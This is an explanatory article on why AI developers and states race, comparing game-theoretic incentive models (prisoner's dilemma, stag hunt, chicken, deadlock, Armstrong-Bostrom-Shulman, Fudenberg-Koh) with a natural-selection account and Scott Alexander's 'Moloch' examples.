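# AI races explained as coordination failures and as natural selection

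## Two explanations of why AI developers race

An AI race is a competition among developers or states to reach more capable artificial intelligence (AI) first, in which a competitor can move faster by sacrificing some safety. Developers here are the organisations that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people think such a race pushes its participants into risks that none of them wants, and they explain this in two ways. In the incentive account, each competitor chooses what serves its own interests, given what the others do. In the selection account, whatever competes best survives, grows and is copied, so it becomes common regardless of what anyone intends.

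Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model almost ready for release. The safety staff at each company want three months to test it. The heads of both companies agree and have told the press so, but both companies release their models after three weeks.

On the incentive account, the head of A chooses three weeks of testing over three months because hurrying is better for A whatever B does. If B tests for three months, A can hurry, reach the market first and win customers, investors and staff. If B hurries, A has to hurry too or arrive after the customers have signed with B. The head of B reasons the same way. Neither is lying about the three months. Each would gladly accept both companies waiting, but neither can bring that about alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes this step for companies in general. One company cuts testing and improves its expected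 position, the others match it, and all end up in much the same positions as before while investing less in safety than they would like.

The selection account starts earlier. Suppose that five years ago a dozen developers tested their models for different lengths of time, some from conviction and some because their first engineers happened to work that way. Those with shorter tests released more often and attracted money and talent. Several slow testers ran out of funds, and others copied the shorter schedule of the developers that were growing. A and B are the companies that remain. Their leaders may never have weighed three weeks of testing against three months, since three weeks is their usual practice and the companies that did it differently are no longer at the frontier. Their regret can be sincere, but it had no effect on which companies survived.

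AI developers describe their race roughly as a coordination failure. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). People inside a company can report why they hurry, but they are less well placed to see what removed the companies that did not.

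### The incentive account as a game

Game theory has terms for the calculation that A's head has made. The players in this game are A and B, and each can choose to test fully or to rush. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. It covers everything the player cares about, so a developer's payoff reflects its fear of an accident as well as its revenue. The theory assumes little about how players think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a rational player as one that can rank outcomes, can see which actions tend to lead to which outcomes, and takes the action that does best given what the others do. A firm or a country can meet this definition, as a person can.

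Suppose that A and B rank the possible outcomes the same way, with invented scores from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each would most like to rush while its rival tests, which brings a lead in the market at some risk of an accident (4). Each would next prefer that both test (3), and then that both rush, which splits the market and carries a larger risk (2). The worst outcome for each is to test while its rival rushes, because it loses the market and is still exposed to the rival's untested model (1).

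| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

In the top left cell, both developers test, and either could go from 3 to 4 by switching to rushing. In the top right cell, A tests while B rushes, and A could go from 1 to 2 by rushing as well. The bottom left cell is the same with the names exchanged. In the bottom right cell, both rush, and neither has a reason to change, because a developer that switched to testing on its own would fall from 2 to 1. A set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, and the bottom right cell is the only one in this table.

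Comparing A's payoffs leads to the same cell more quickly. If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. Rushing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever B does, and by symmetry it is B's too. Yet each developer gets 3 if both test and only 2 if both rush. A game with this order of payoffs is called a prisoner's dilemma, after the mathematician Albert Tucker's story about two suspects held separately. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep silent.

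Only the order of the four numbers matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs. Trust alone therefore does not solve the problem for A and B, because A would still gain by rushing even if B could prove that it was going to test for three months.

Actual developers may not be in this position. Axios called their situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because AI may be safer if everyone slows together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That establishes two of the comparisons in the table, that both testing beats both rushing and that rushing beats testing when the rival rushes. It doesn't establish the third, that a developer would rush even if it knew its rival was testing. If developers instead prefer to test when their rival tests, the 3 and 4 in the table switch places and the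 result is a different game, in which trust would help a great deal.

People do not always make the choice that the payoff table favors. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the RAND Corporation researchers usually credited with discovering the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection, the equivalent of rushing every time. Nash replied that a long series of rounds is not the same game as a single one, because players can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. AI developers release model after model against the same rivals, so their situation looks more like the repeated game than a single round.

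Both the incentive account and the selection account can explain results that nobody intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory illustrates this for the incentive account with soldiers in a line under attack. Each soldier reasons that his own stand is unlikely to decide the battle and may well kill him, so they all run, although each would have preferred that all stand and fight. Nobody intended the rout, but each soldier intended to run and had a reason to. The selection account can explain an outcome even when the actors have no such intentions or reasons.

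### The selection account as evolution

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard short statement of what natural selection requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, listed three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in their form, their workings or their behaviour.
2. Differences in fitness: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

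A population changes as long as Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold. These conditions do not require genes, and Lewontin noted that inheritance could just as well be cultural. They do not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share of the total rises even though neither takes anything from the other. Likewise, a market with room for every AI developer would not remove the selection pressure for speed, as long as developers that moved faster also grew faster.

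In the case of A and B, variation is the spread of testing times among developers. Fitness is the rate at which a variant survives, grows or is copied, relative to its rivals. Inheritance is a company's tendency to test next year much as it did this year, and its imitators' tendency to test as it does. This condition is the most open to doubt. If every developer chose its testing time anew for each release, based on what rivals were doing that month, nothing would carry over for selection to act on, and the incentive account would explain the whole case.

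The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith refines Lewontin's list in ways that matter for companies. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), he argues that the trait has to be heritable, but success itself does not. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation is taller, even if height is no longer an advantage by then. Short testing could spread in the same way and outlast the conditions that once rewarded it. The selection account has more difficulty with a population in which no one reproduces and one type dies of disease faster than another. The mix of types changes, but Godfrey-Smith largely accepts that such culling is only a part of natural selection and does not amount to it. There are few frontier developers. If the slow testers among them merely went bankrupt, and no one copied the fast testers or founded new companies like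 them, "selection" would be a loose word for what had happened.

The selection account does not require anyone to want or understand the result, though it allows for both. Godfrey-Smith notes that preference and choice are important causes in many cases of natural selection, and that variation need not be random. A developer may choose a short testing schedule after long thought, but on the selection account, the schedule becomes common because of what then happens to the developers who use it.

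Under the three conditions, the practice that spreads can be safe or dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. By this account, the other companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. This is one executive's impression of their own company's influence, given without figures. If it is right, careful practices can be copied as well as careless ones. Anecdotes like this can't easily separate the two explanations, because the rivals were copying something that worked and also responding to an incentive, the wish to hire.

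The two explanations are also close mathematically. In evolutionary game theory, the payoffs in a table stand for fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a large population whose members meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma. Those who cooperate always do worse than the average, so there are fewer of them in each generation, even though no one reasons about what to do. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, models developers this way, with a safe option that is slow and costly and an unsafe one that skips tests. Under both explanations, the outcome is the bottom right cell of the table above.

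Lewontin cautioned that biologists had more than enough theory about selection on things other than individual organisms, but almost no direct evidence for it. The same caution still applies to companies. It is easy to show that a population of companies could evolve, but showing that it has done so takes data on which companies grew, which failed and which copied others.

### Questions for the comparison

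Both accounts lead to the same outcome, and both contradict the simpler explanation that developers race because reckless people run them. If A gets a new head and nothing else changes, both accounts still predict trouble. They differ if the new head cares enough about safety to accept second place. On the incentive account, A's payoffs have changed, so A tests for three months and one fewer developer is racing. On the selection account, that also happens, but over the next few years A loses ground, no one copies its habits, and the frontier fills up with developers whose heads care less about safety. The incentive account therefore supports trying to change what developers want or expect, while the selection account implies that this effort is wasted unless careful developers can also survive.

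Both explanations may be true. Rational conduct may itself consist of dispositions "built by natural, cultural or market selection", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory. Perhaps A's head makes this calculation because companies whose heads made other calculations no longer exist. Comparing the explanations therefore requires cases where they lead to different predictions.

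The two explanations differ on how soon developers respond to a change in incentives. Developers who choose their actions can respond before the change takes effect. If a government announces heavy fines for untested models from next year, the incentive account predicts that existing companies will start testing for longer now. Selection acts only on past results, so selection alone would produce the change later, as some developers decline, others grow, and developers imitate one another. Old habits may also persist after they stop being advantageous.

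The incentive account would be weakened if developers kept rushing when they knew that rushing no longer served them. The selection account would be weakened if developers that tested slowly grew as fast as those that tested quickly, or if all developers changed their testing in the same month without any company rising, failing or imitating another. Public statements provide little evidence for choosing between the accounts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive the race, but observes that Amodei's company is currently winning it. A leading company that asks everyone to slow down may prefer shared restraint to a shared rush, as in the table, or may want the race to stop while it is ahead.

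The two explanations can suggest different remedies. Drug makers compete hard to reach the market but seldom by skimping on safety, which Grey and Segerie attribute to strict approval rules, liability for harm, and doctors and patients who prefer proven medicines. The incentive explanation is that these work because managers foresee the rejected application and the lawsuit. The selection explanation is that they work because a firm that skips its trials has nothing to sell, and nobody copies it. An approval rule changes both managers' incentives and which firms survive. A private promise between A and B to test for three months changes only their incentives, and they can still lose their customers to a third developer that is ready in three weeks, perhaps one that nobody has founded yet.

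## Collective action problems, races to the bottom and the games behind them

Whether a private promise between A and B would hold depends on which game they are playing. People who describe AI races often use several terms interchangeably, but three of them mean different things.

In a collective action problem, a group would gain if its members all acted, but no member has reason to act alone. Suppose that A, B and ten other developers would all be safer if each published full accounts of its models' dangerous failures. A developer that publishes bears the embarrassment, while all twelve share the benefit whether they publish or not, so nobody publishes. The group misses a gain, but no standard falls. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply the term to the race itself. Each actor has a reason to seek the advantage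 of being first, and uncoordinated development may raise the risk of catastrophe for everyone.

In a race to the bottom, competitors lower a standard step by step, each in response to the others. For example, competitor A might cut its testing from twelve weeks to ten, B might respond with eight, and A might then go to six. The term refers to this series of cuts, however low they go. Grey and Segerie describe the approval rules and liability that restrain drug makers as raising the "bottom" for the whole industry.

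In a multipolar trap, several competitors each sacrifice something they value, and none can stop alone. For example, the researchers at five developers might all believe in publishing their methods. If one developer stops publishing to protect its lead and the others follow, all five end up keeping secrets although all would prefer openness. Any developer that resumed publishing alone would hand its work to four rivals. A race to the bottom can lead competitors into a multipolar trap, and getting out is a collective action problem.

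### Four orders of payoffs

These terms don't specify how the competitors rank the possible outcomes, and what could help them depends on that ranking. A faces four possible outcomes: leading (A rushes while B tests), mutual restraint (both test), mutual racing (both rush) and trailing (A tests while B rushes). If B ranks its own outcomes the same way, four rankings matter most for AI races.

| Game | A's ranking, best to worst | Stable outcomes | Consequence for a race |
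|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | leading, mutual restraint, mutual racing, trailing | both rush | promises fail unless something changes the payoffs |
| Stag hunt | mutual restraint, leading, mutual racing, trailing | both test, or both rush | restraint holds if each side is confident of the other |
| Chicken | leading, mutual restraint, trailing, mutual racing | one rushes and the other tests | each side tries to look unable to slow down |
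| Deadlock | leading, mutual racing, mutual restraint, trailing | both rush | neither side wants a mutual slowdown |

In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the others waits for the stag, and one who doubts them goes after a hare. In chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face, but both die if neither swerves. An AI race would be a game of chicken if disaster were nearly certain when both developers rushed, so that each would rather fall behind than have both rush. One developer might then sign contracts it cannot cancel for computer chips, to convince its rival that only the rival can still slow down.

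A deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma look the same from outside because both developers rush in each. But developers in a prisoner's dilemma would sign an enforceable agreement that made them both slow down, while developers in a deadlock would refuse, even if they had told the press they wanted to slow down.

Strictly speaking, a coordination failure occurs when players settle on one equilibrium although another would be better for all of them. This can happen in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium. The difference matters in practice because inspections and frequent contact may be enough to end a coordination failure, while a prisoner's dilemma calls for penalties or rewards that change the payoff from rushing.

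### Choosing how much safety to give up

The four games offer only two choices, but a developer can cut its testing by a little or a lot. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this with several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Their race has four steps:

1. Each team receives a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ.
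2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as hoped. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity", e, if a rival's AI succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting, since a team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety.

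Suppose first that n teams all have the same safety level s, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s times e. But in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway, it now wins with a more dangerous AI. The gain and loss balance at the Nash equilibrium, where s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the equilibrium is complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium by repeatedly cutting safety slightly in response to one another, which is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, with the equilibrium as the bottom.

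Knowledge of capabilities makes matters worse in most cases. For µ = 2 and full enmity, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all teams' capabilities are public, the danger comes from a close contest. The leading team lowers its safety until the runner-up would rather let it win than cut safety further to overtake it. At full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

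Public knowledge can, however, be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill matters little. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. With µ = 5 and an enmity of one half, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to just over 1 percent. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend merging teams and building trust between them in most circumstances.

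### A race in which developers can slow down

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, so none of them can slow down in response to another. In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown, the economists Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models firms that can respond to each other in this way. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

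At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than full speed. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. During a pause, the hazard remains until the threshold catches up with the capability of existing systems.

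A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so both firms profit when both advance. Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways the firms can behave, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always advance at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level on the threshold advance exactly as fast as safety does. If one firm is behind, it advances at full speed to catch up, and the leader chooses when to pause for it.

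Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the "effective hazard", a single constant rate that sums up how dangerous racing from the threshold would be. Two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not. The term 1 − g is the extra speed that racing brings, and α − β is the growth in profit when both firms advance. In this region the extra growth is worth more to the firms than the danger costs them.
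- Between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A leader would now gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so both equilibria exist. If the rival never slows down, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races. The leader slows down if the rival will pace once it has caught up.

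Of the four games, the low-risk region resembles a deadlock, because both firms do better racing together than pacing together. The middle region resembles a stag hunt. None of the three regions is a prisoner's dilemma, because the firms see each other's progress and can respond at once. If one firm stops pacing, its rival speeds up too, so the first firm gains no lasting lead.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favor pacing. But in a version where the hazard rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. If the frontier starts too far above the threshold, even firms that follow the pacing strategy will race, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

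A firm can respond to its rival only if it can see what the rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only on deployment, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag and build a lead that its rival never closes. When the hazard is intermediate and never gets very high, pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than a critical length. With a longer lag, both firms would still prefer pacing together, but each would gain by breaking away, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased models would shorten the lag.

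The two papers reach opposite conclusions about transparency. In the older model, teams learn about their rivals before making their only choice, and they use the information only to judge how much safety they must give up to win. In the newer one, firms learn about their rivals while they can still change speed, and they are deterred from breaking away because their rivals could respond. Disclosing internal capabilities therefore seems more useful early in a long race than just before the finish, when a developer might learn that it is narrowly behind and have time for only one last sprint.

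### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

For states, the prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before they attack it. It has four premises:

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to dominate all the others.
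3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains this advantage.
4. Some rival is racing to AGI already or is likely to.

The second and third premises determine most of the payoffs. If AGI brings dominance, leading is better than mutual restraint. If a rival's dominance is a disaster for one's own country, trailing is the worst outcome, so racing is the best response to a rival that races. Many supporters of racing also accept that a race is dangerous, which makes mutual racing worse than mutual restraint. Together, these rankings form a prisoner's dilemma.

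The fourth premise is irrelevant in that game. Racing is the dominant strategy, so it should not matter whether China, for example, is trying to build AGI quickly. People who think it does matter, and who would be content to wait if China waited, are describing a stag hunt.

Abraham and colleagues use one comparison to determine which of the two games applies. In their model, two countries each develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents risks such as losing control of the AGI or a war between great powers.

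If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expectation and incurs the shared cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, but if c is larger, mutual restraint also becomes an equilibrium. Suppose being first is worth 10 (A), being second is worth 2 (B), and the slower country has a 20 percent chance of winning (x). The gain from accelerating is then 0.3 times 8, or 2.4, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once c exceeds 2.4.

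In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does best to accelerate too. This follows from the assumption, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation of their model, that one accelerating country creates all the risk and a second adds none. If the second country did add risk, it could do better by staying at the baseline even when its rival accelerates.

### The case for a stag hunt

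*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same premises. It accepts that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. It argues that a race would then raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the technology and damage to liberal democracy. Part of the reasoning is that a larger prize gives the losing side a stronger motive to attack before the leader finishes. The paper calls the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

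Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at a stag hunt by revising the racing countries' payoffs in three stages. Each score is one country's payoff, and only the order of the scores is meaningful.

| Outcome | Racers' view | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize | After counting the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mutual restraint | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
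| Mutual racing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trailing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision lowers the value of mutual racing. Some supporters of racing hope that safety researchers will learn to make AI systems act as intended, with help from more advanced systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this would remove only one danger. A government could still misuse an obedient AGI, a rival could still start a war to avoid domination, and people could still gradually hand over power to AI systems under competitive pressure. They also argue that racing undermines the research itself. Finding a dangerous ability in a test is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

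Their second revision lowers the value of leading. A one-level lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, and a large lead is hard to keep because rivals can steal a finished model or sabotage or bomb a data center. AI that rapidly improved itself might open up a larger gap, but it would also raise the chance that nobody stayed in control.

After these two revisions, leading the race is worth the same to a state as mutual restraint. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing still does as well as restraint against a rival that waits and better against a rival that races, so a self-interested state would probably race. The game becomes a stag hunt only with the third revision, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on the grounds that states that cooperate can share safety research, set common rules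 and verify that others follow them. The paper's argument depends mostly on this revision, which assumes that such cooperation is achievable.

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be for the race to be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If one side builds it alone, that side either wins, or loses control of it and causes a catastrophe for both. Building alone is worse than mutual restraint once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a stag hunt whenever the probability is above 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. A reader objected that a leader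 who hoped to escape death from old age might value winning far more, which would raise the threshold.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states chooses either to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause, which is completely safe. The outcome depends on the gap in their capabilities, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and the harm from losing control. The paper distinguishes four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they are in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, each would pause whatever the other did. In Subversion, the leading state pauses while the weaker one races to overtake it, as can also happen in a game of chicken.

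The formulas in the paper's appendix show how states' choices depend on how bad losing control would be. If two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, both race when losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above that, both pause. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, since a state is less tempted to race when it doubts that racing will work.

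In practice, the prospects for a moratorium depend on how bad leaders believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but they argue that concern is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the government AI safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence is weak for their purpose because it shows only that researchers and the public are worried and that governments wanted to study the problem, not that any government values avoiding a catastrophe above winning. In its AI plan of July 2025, the US government called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. The paper is also not independent of the other work on this side of the dispute. Leonard Dung is one of its seven authors, and two others are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition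 on superintelligence.

### The racers' reply

Supporters of racing answer that the value of mutual restraint is irrelevant if nobody can rely on it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two of them at length. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 predictions about AI reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, thinks any government that takes AGI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a few months' delay could leave it behind permanently. He also thinks any treaty would be unstable because "breakout", a sudden dash to superintelligence, would be too easy.

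Hunter Ash, writing on social media in 2026, argues that AGI is not comparable to nuclear weapons because making it and "firing" it are the same action. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and it can retaliate if another country strikes first. But a country that keeps to a treaty while its rival builds AGI in secret has nothing to retaliate with. On this view, restraint would make sense only if the chance of catastrophe were well above 50 percent.

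The 50 percent figure holds only if a catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good, which few people would accept. Ash's other point is stronger. It means a country has to be more confident that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice. The game is still a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that was sure of its rival would still prefer restraint. With the final scores in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one third. If trailing scores −10 instead of 0, the chance has to be above 85 percent, and few governments have that much confidence in an adversary.

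Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a related objection, that if a rival is going to race anyway, most of the danger will exist regardless, so joining in adds little risk and greatly reduces the chance of domination. They take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race. But they deny that any rival is certain to, and argue that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to do the same. In mid-2025 they did not think a race to AGI between states had begun, citing low government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the free release of many advanced models.

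Many of those who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, and many who call it a stag hunt, accept that mutual racing is worse than mutual restraint. In both games, racing is the better response to a rival that is certain to race, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether that holds for actual states. The two sides disagree about how dangerous winning would be and, above all, about whether a state could detect a secret project in time. If it could not, a stag hunt would probably end like a prisoner's dilemma, with both states racing.

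### Payoffs chosen afterwards

Researchers in this dispute model roughly the same facts as different games, which points to the main weakness of the incentive account. Someone who already knows the outcome can usually find payoffs that explain it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need to change only three scores to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the result depends on whether c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), and nobody has measured any of these quantities. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and proliferation, to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

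An analyst can explain a rush by concluding that developers thought the danger was small or the prize was large, and a slowdown by concluding that they had become more worried. Both explanations may be correct, but the account fits either outcome, so neither could have counted against it. Developers' statements about their own payoffs don't help much, since a company in a deadlock has good reasons to talk as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma.

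Researchers can test the incentive account if they fix the payoffs before looking at the behavior, or predict only the direction of a change. Armstrong and colleagues predict that more competitors will make a race more dangerous in most conditions. Fudenberg and Koh predict that firms will find it easier to hold back if they reveal their internal AI models sooner. But these predictions test particular models more than the account as a whole. Suppose a government made developers disclose their unreleased AI models. A slowdown would fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, while further cuts to testing would fit the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Either result would be evidence against one of the models, but a supporter of the incentive account could accept either.

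## What "Moloch" stands for

Writers on AI risk often use the name Moloch for everything that the incentive and selection accounts try to explain. Moloch was an ancient god to whom worshippers traditionally are said to have sacrificed children. In the poem "Howl", Allen Ginsberg gave the name to whatever fills modern cities with prisons, smokestacks and asylums. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) borrowed the name from Ginsberg to ask who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it.

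Alexander imagines a country with two rules that every citizen hates. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, criticizes one or fails to enforce one. Citizens obey because each expects the others to enforce the rules. This is a coordination failure in the strict sense, because nobody can safely stop first, even though nobody would have a reason to start again if everyone stopped at once.

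Alexander then gives fourteen less artificial examples, which he calls multipolar traps. In all of them, he says, people competing for one thing get a chance to do better at it by giving up something else they value. "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." Once all the remaining competitors have made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, but all of them are worse off. The process continues until they have nothing left to give up.

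The two quoted sentences describe different mechanisms. If the sacrifice brings prosperity, anyone who notices this has a reason to make it, as in the incentive account. If those who refuse die out, the sacrifice becomes universal even if nobody notices the benefit, as in the selection account. Later definitions also mix the two. Ruby and Ravid's *Moloch*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum wiki, calls the situation a "bad Nash equilibrium". But in its example, a scientist who refuses to spend ever more time on grant applications "would soon be replaced by one who still does". An equilibrium requires only that the scientist would lose by refusing, not that another scientist would take their place.

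### Sorting the examples

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* (Artir, 2015), a reply on the blog Nintil, gives the figures. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. When all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches off the filter earns $999 and leaves the others with $699. Switching off saves $300 and costs that farmer $1, however many others have done it. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. It is an incentive case because the farmers can calculate that they earn more by switching off their filters, and no farm has to fail before the lake fills with waste.

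Selection and incentives could lead to different results if a filter cost only 50 cents a month. A farmer who switched it off would save 50 cents but lose $1 to dirtier water, so the incentive account predicts that the filters stay on. But that farmer would still earn 50 cents more than each neighbor, since the neighbors would lose the same $1 and also pay for their filters. If farmers simply copied whoever earned the most, or if the least profitable farms closed first, the filters would disappear anyway, because selection depends on how much a farmer earns relative to the neighbors rather than on whether the farmer would have earned more by keeping the filter on.

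The dollar auction is also an incentive case. In this game, which the economist Martin Shubik invented, two people bid for a dollar and both pay what they bid, but only the winner gets the dollar (Gizmodo, *Game theory explains why you're willing to pay more than a dollar*). Suppose one player has bid 90 cents and the other 95. The first player loses 90 cents by stopping but breaks even by winning with a bid of $1. The second player then loses 95 cents by stopping but only 5 cents by winning at $1.05, and the same reasoning can lead both to bid far more than a dollar. The bids rise because each choice seems sensible, not because players die out or copy a rival's strategy.

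Alexander's story of the rats is an example of natural selection. A few rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until the island reaches its capacity of ten thousand, and then some of each generation starve. One sect gives up art to look for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it goes extinct. Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection all hold, because the sects differ, they survive at different rates, and the young live as their parents did. Foresight doesn't help, because if some rats realize that the island's nuts are running out and begin to ration them, greedier sects outbreed them.

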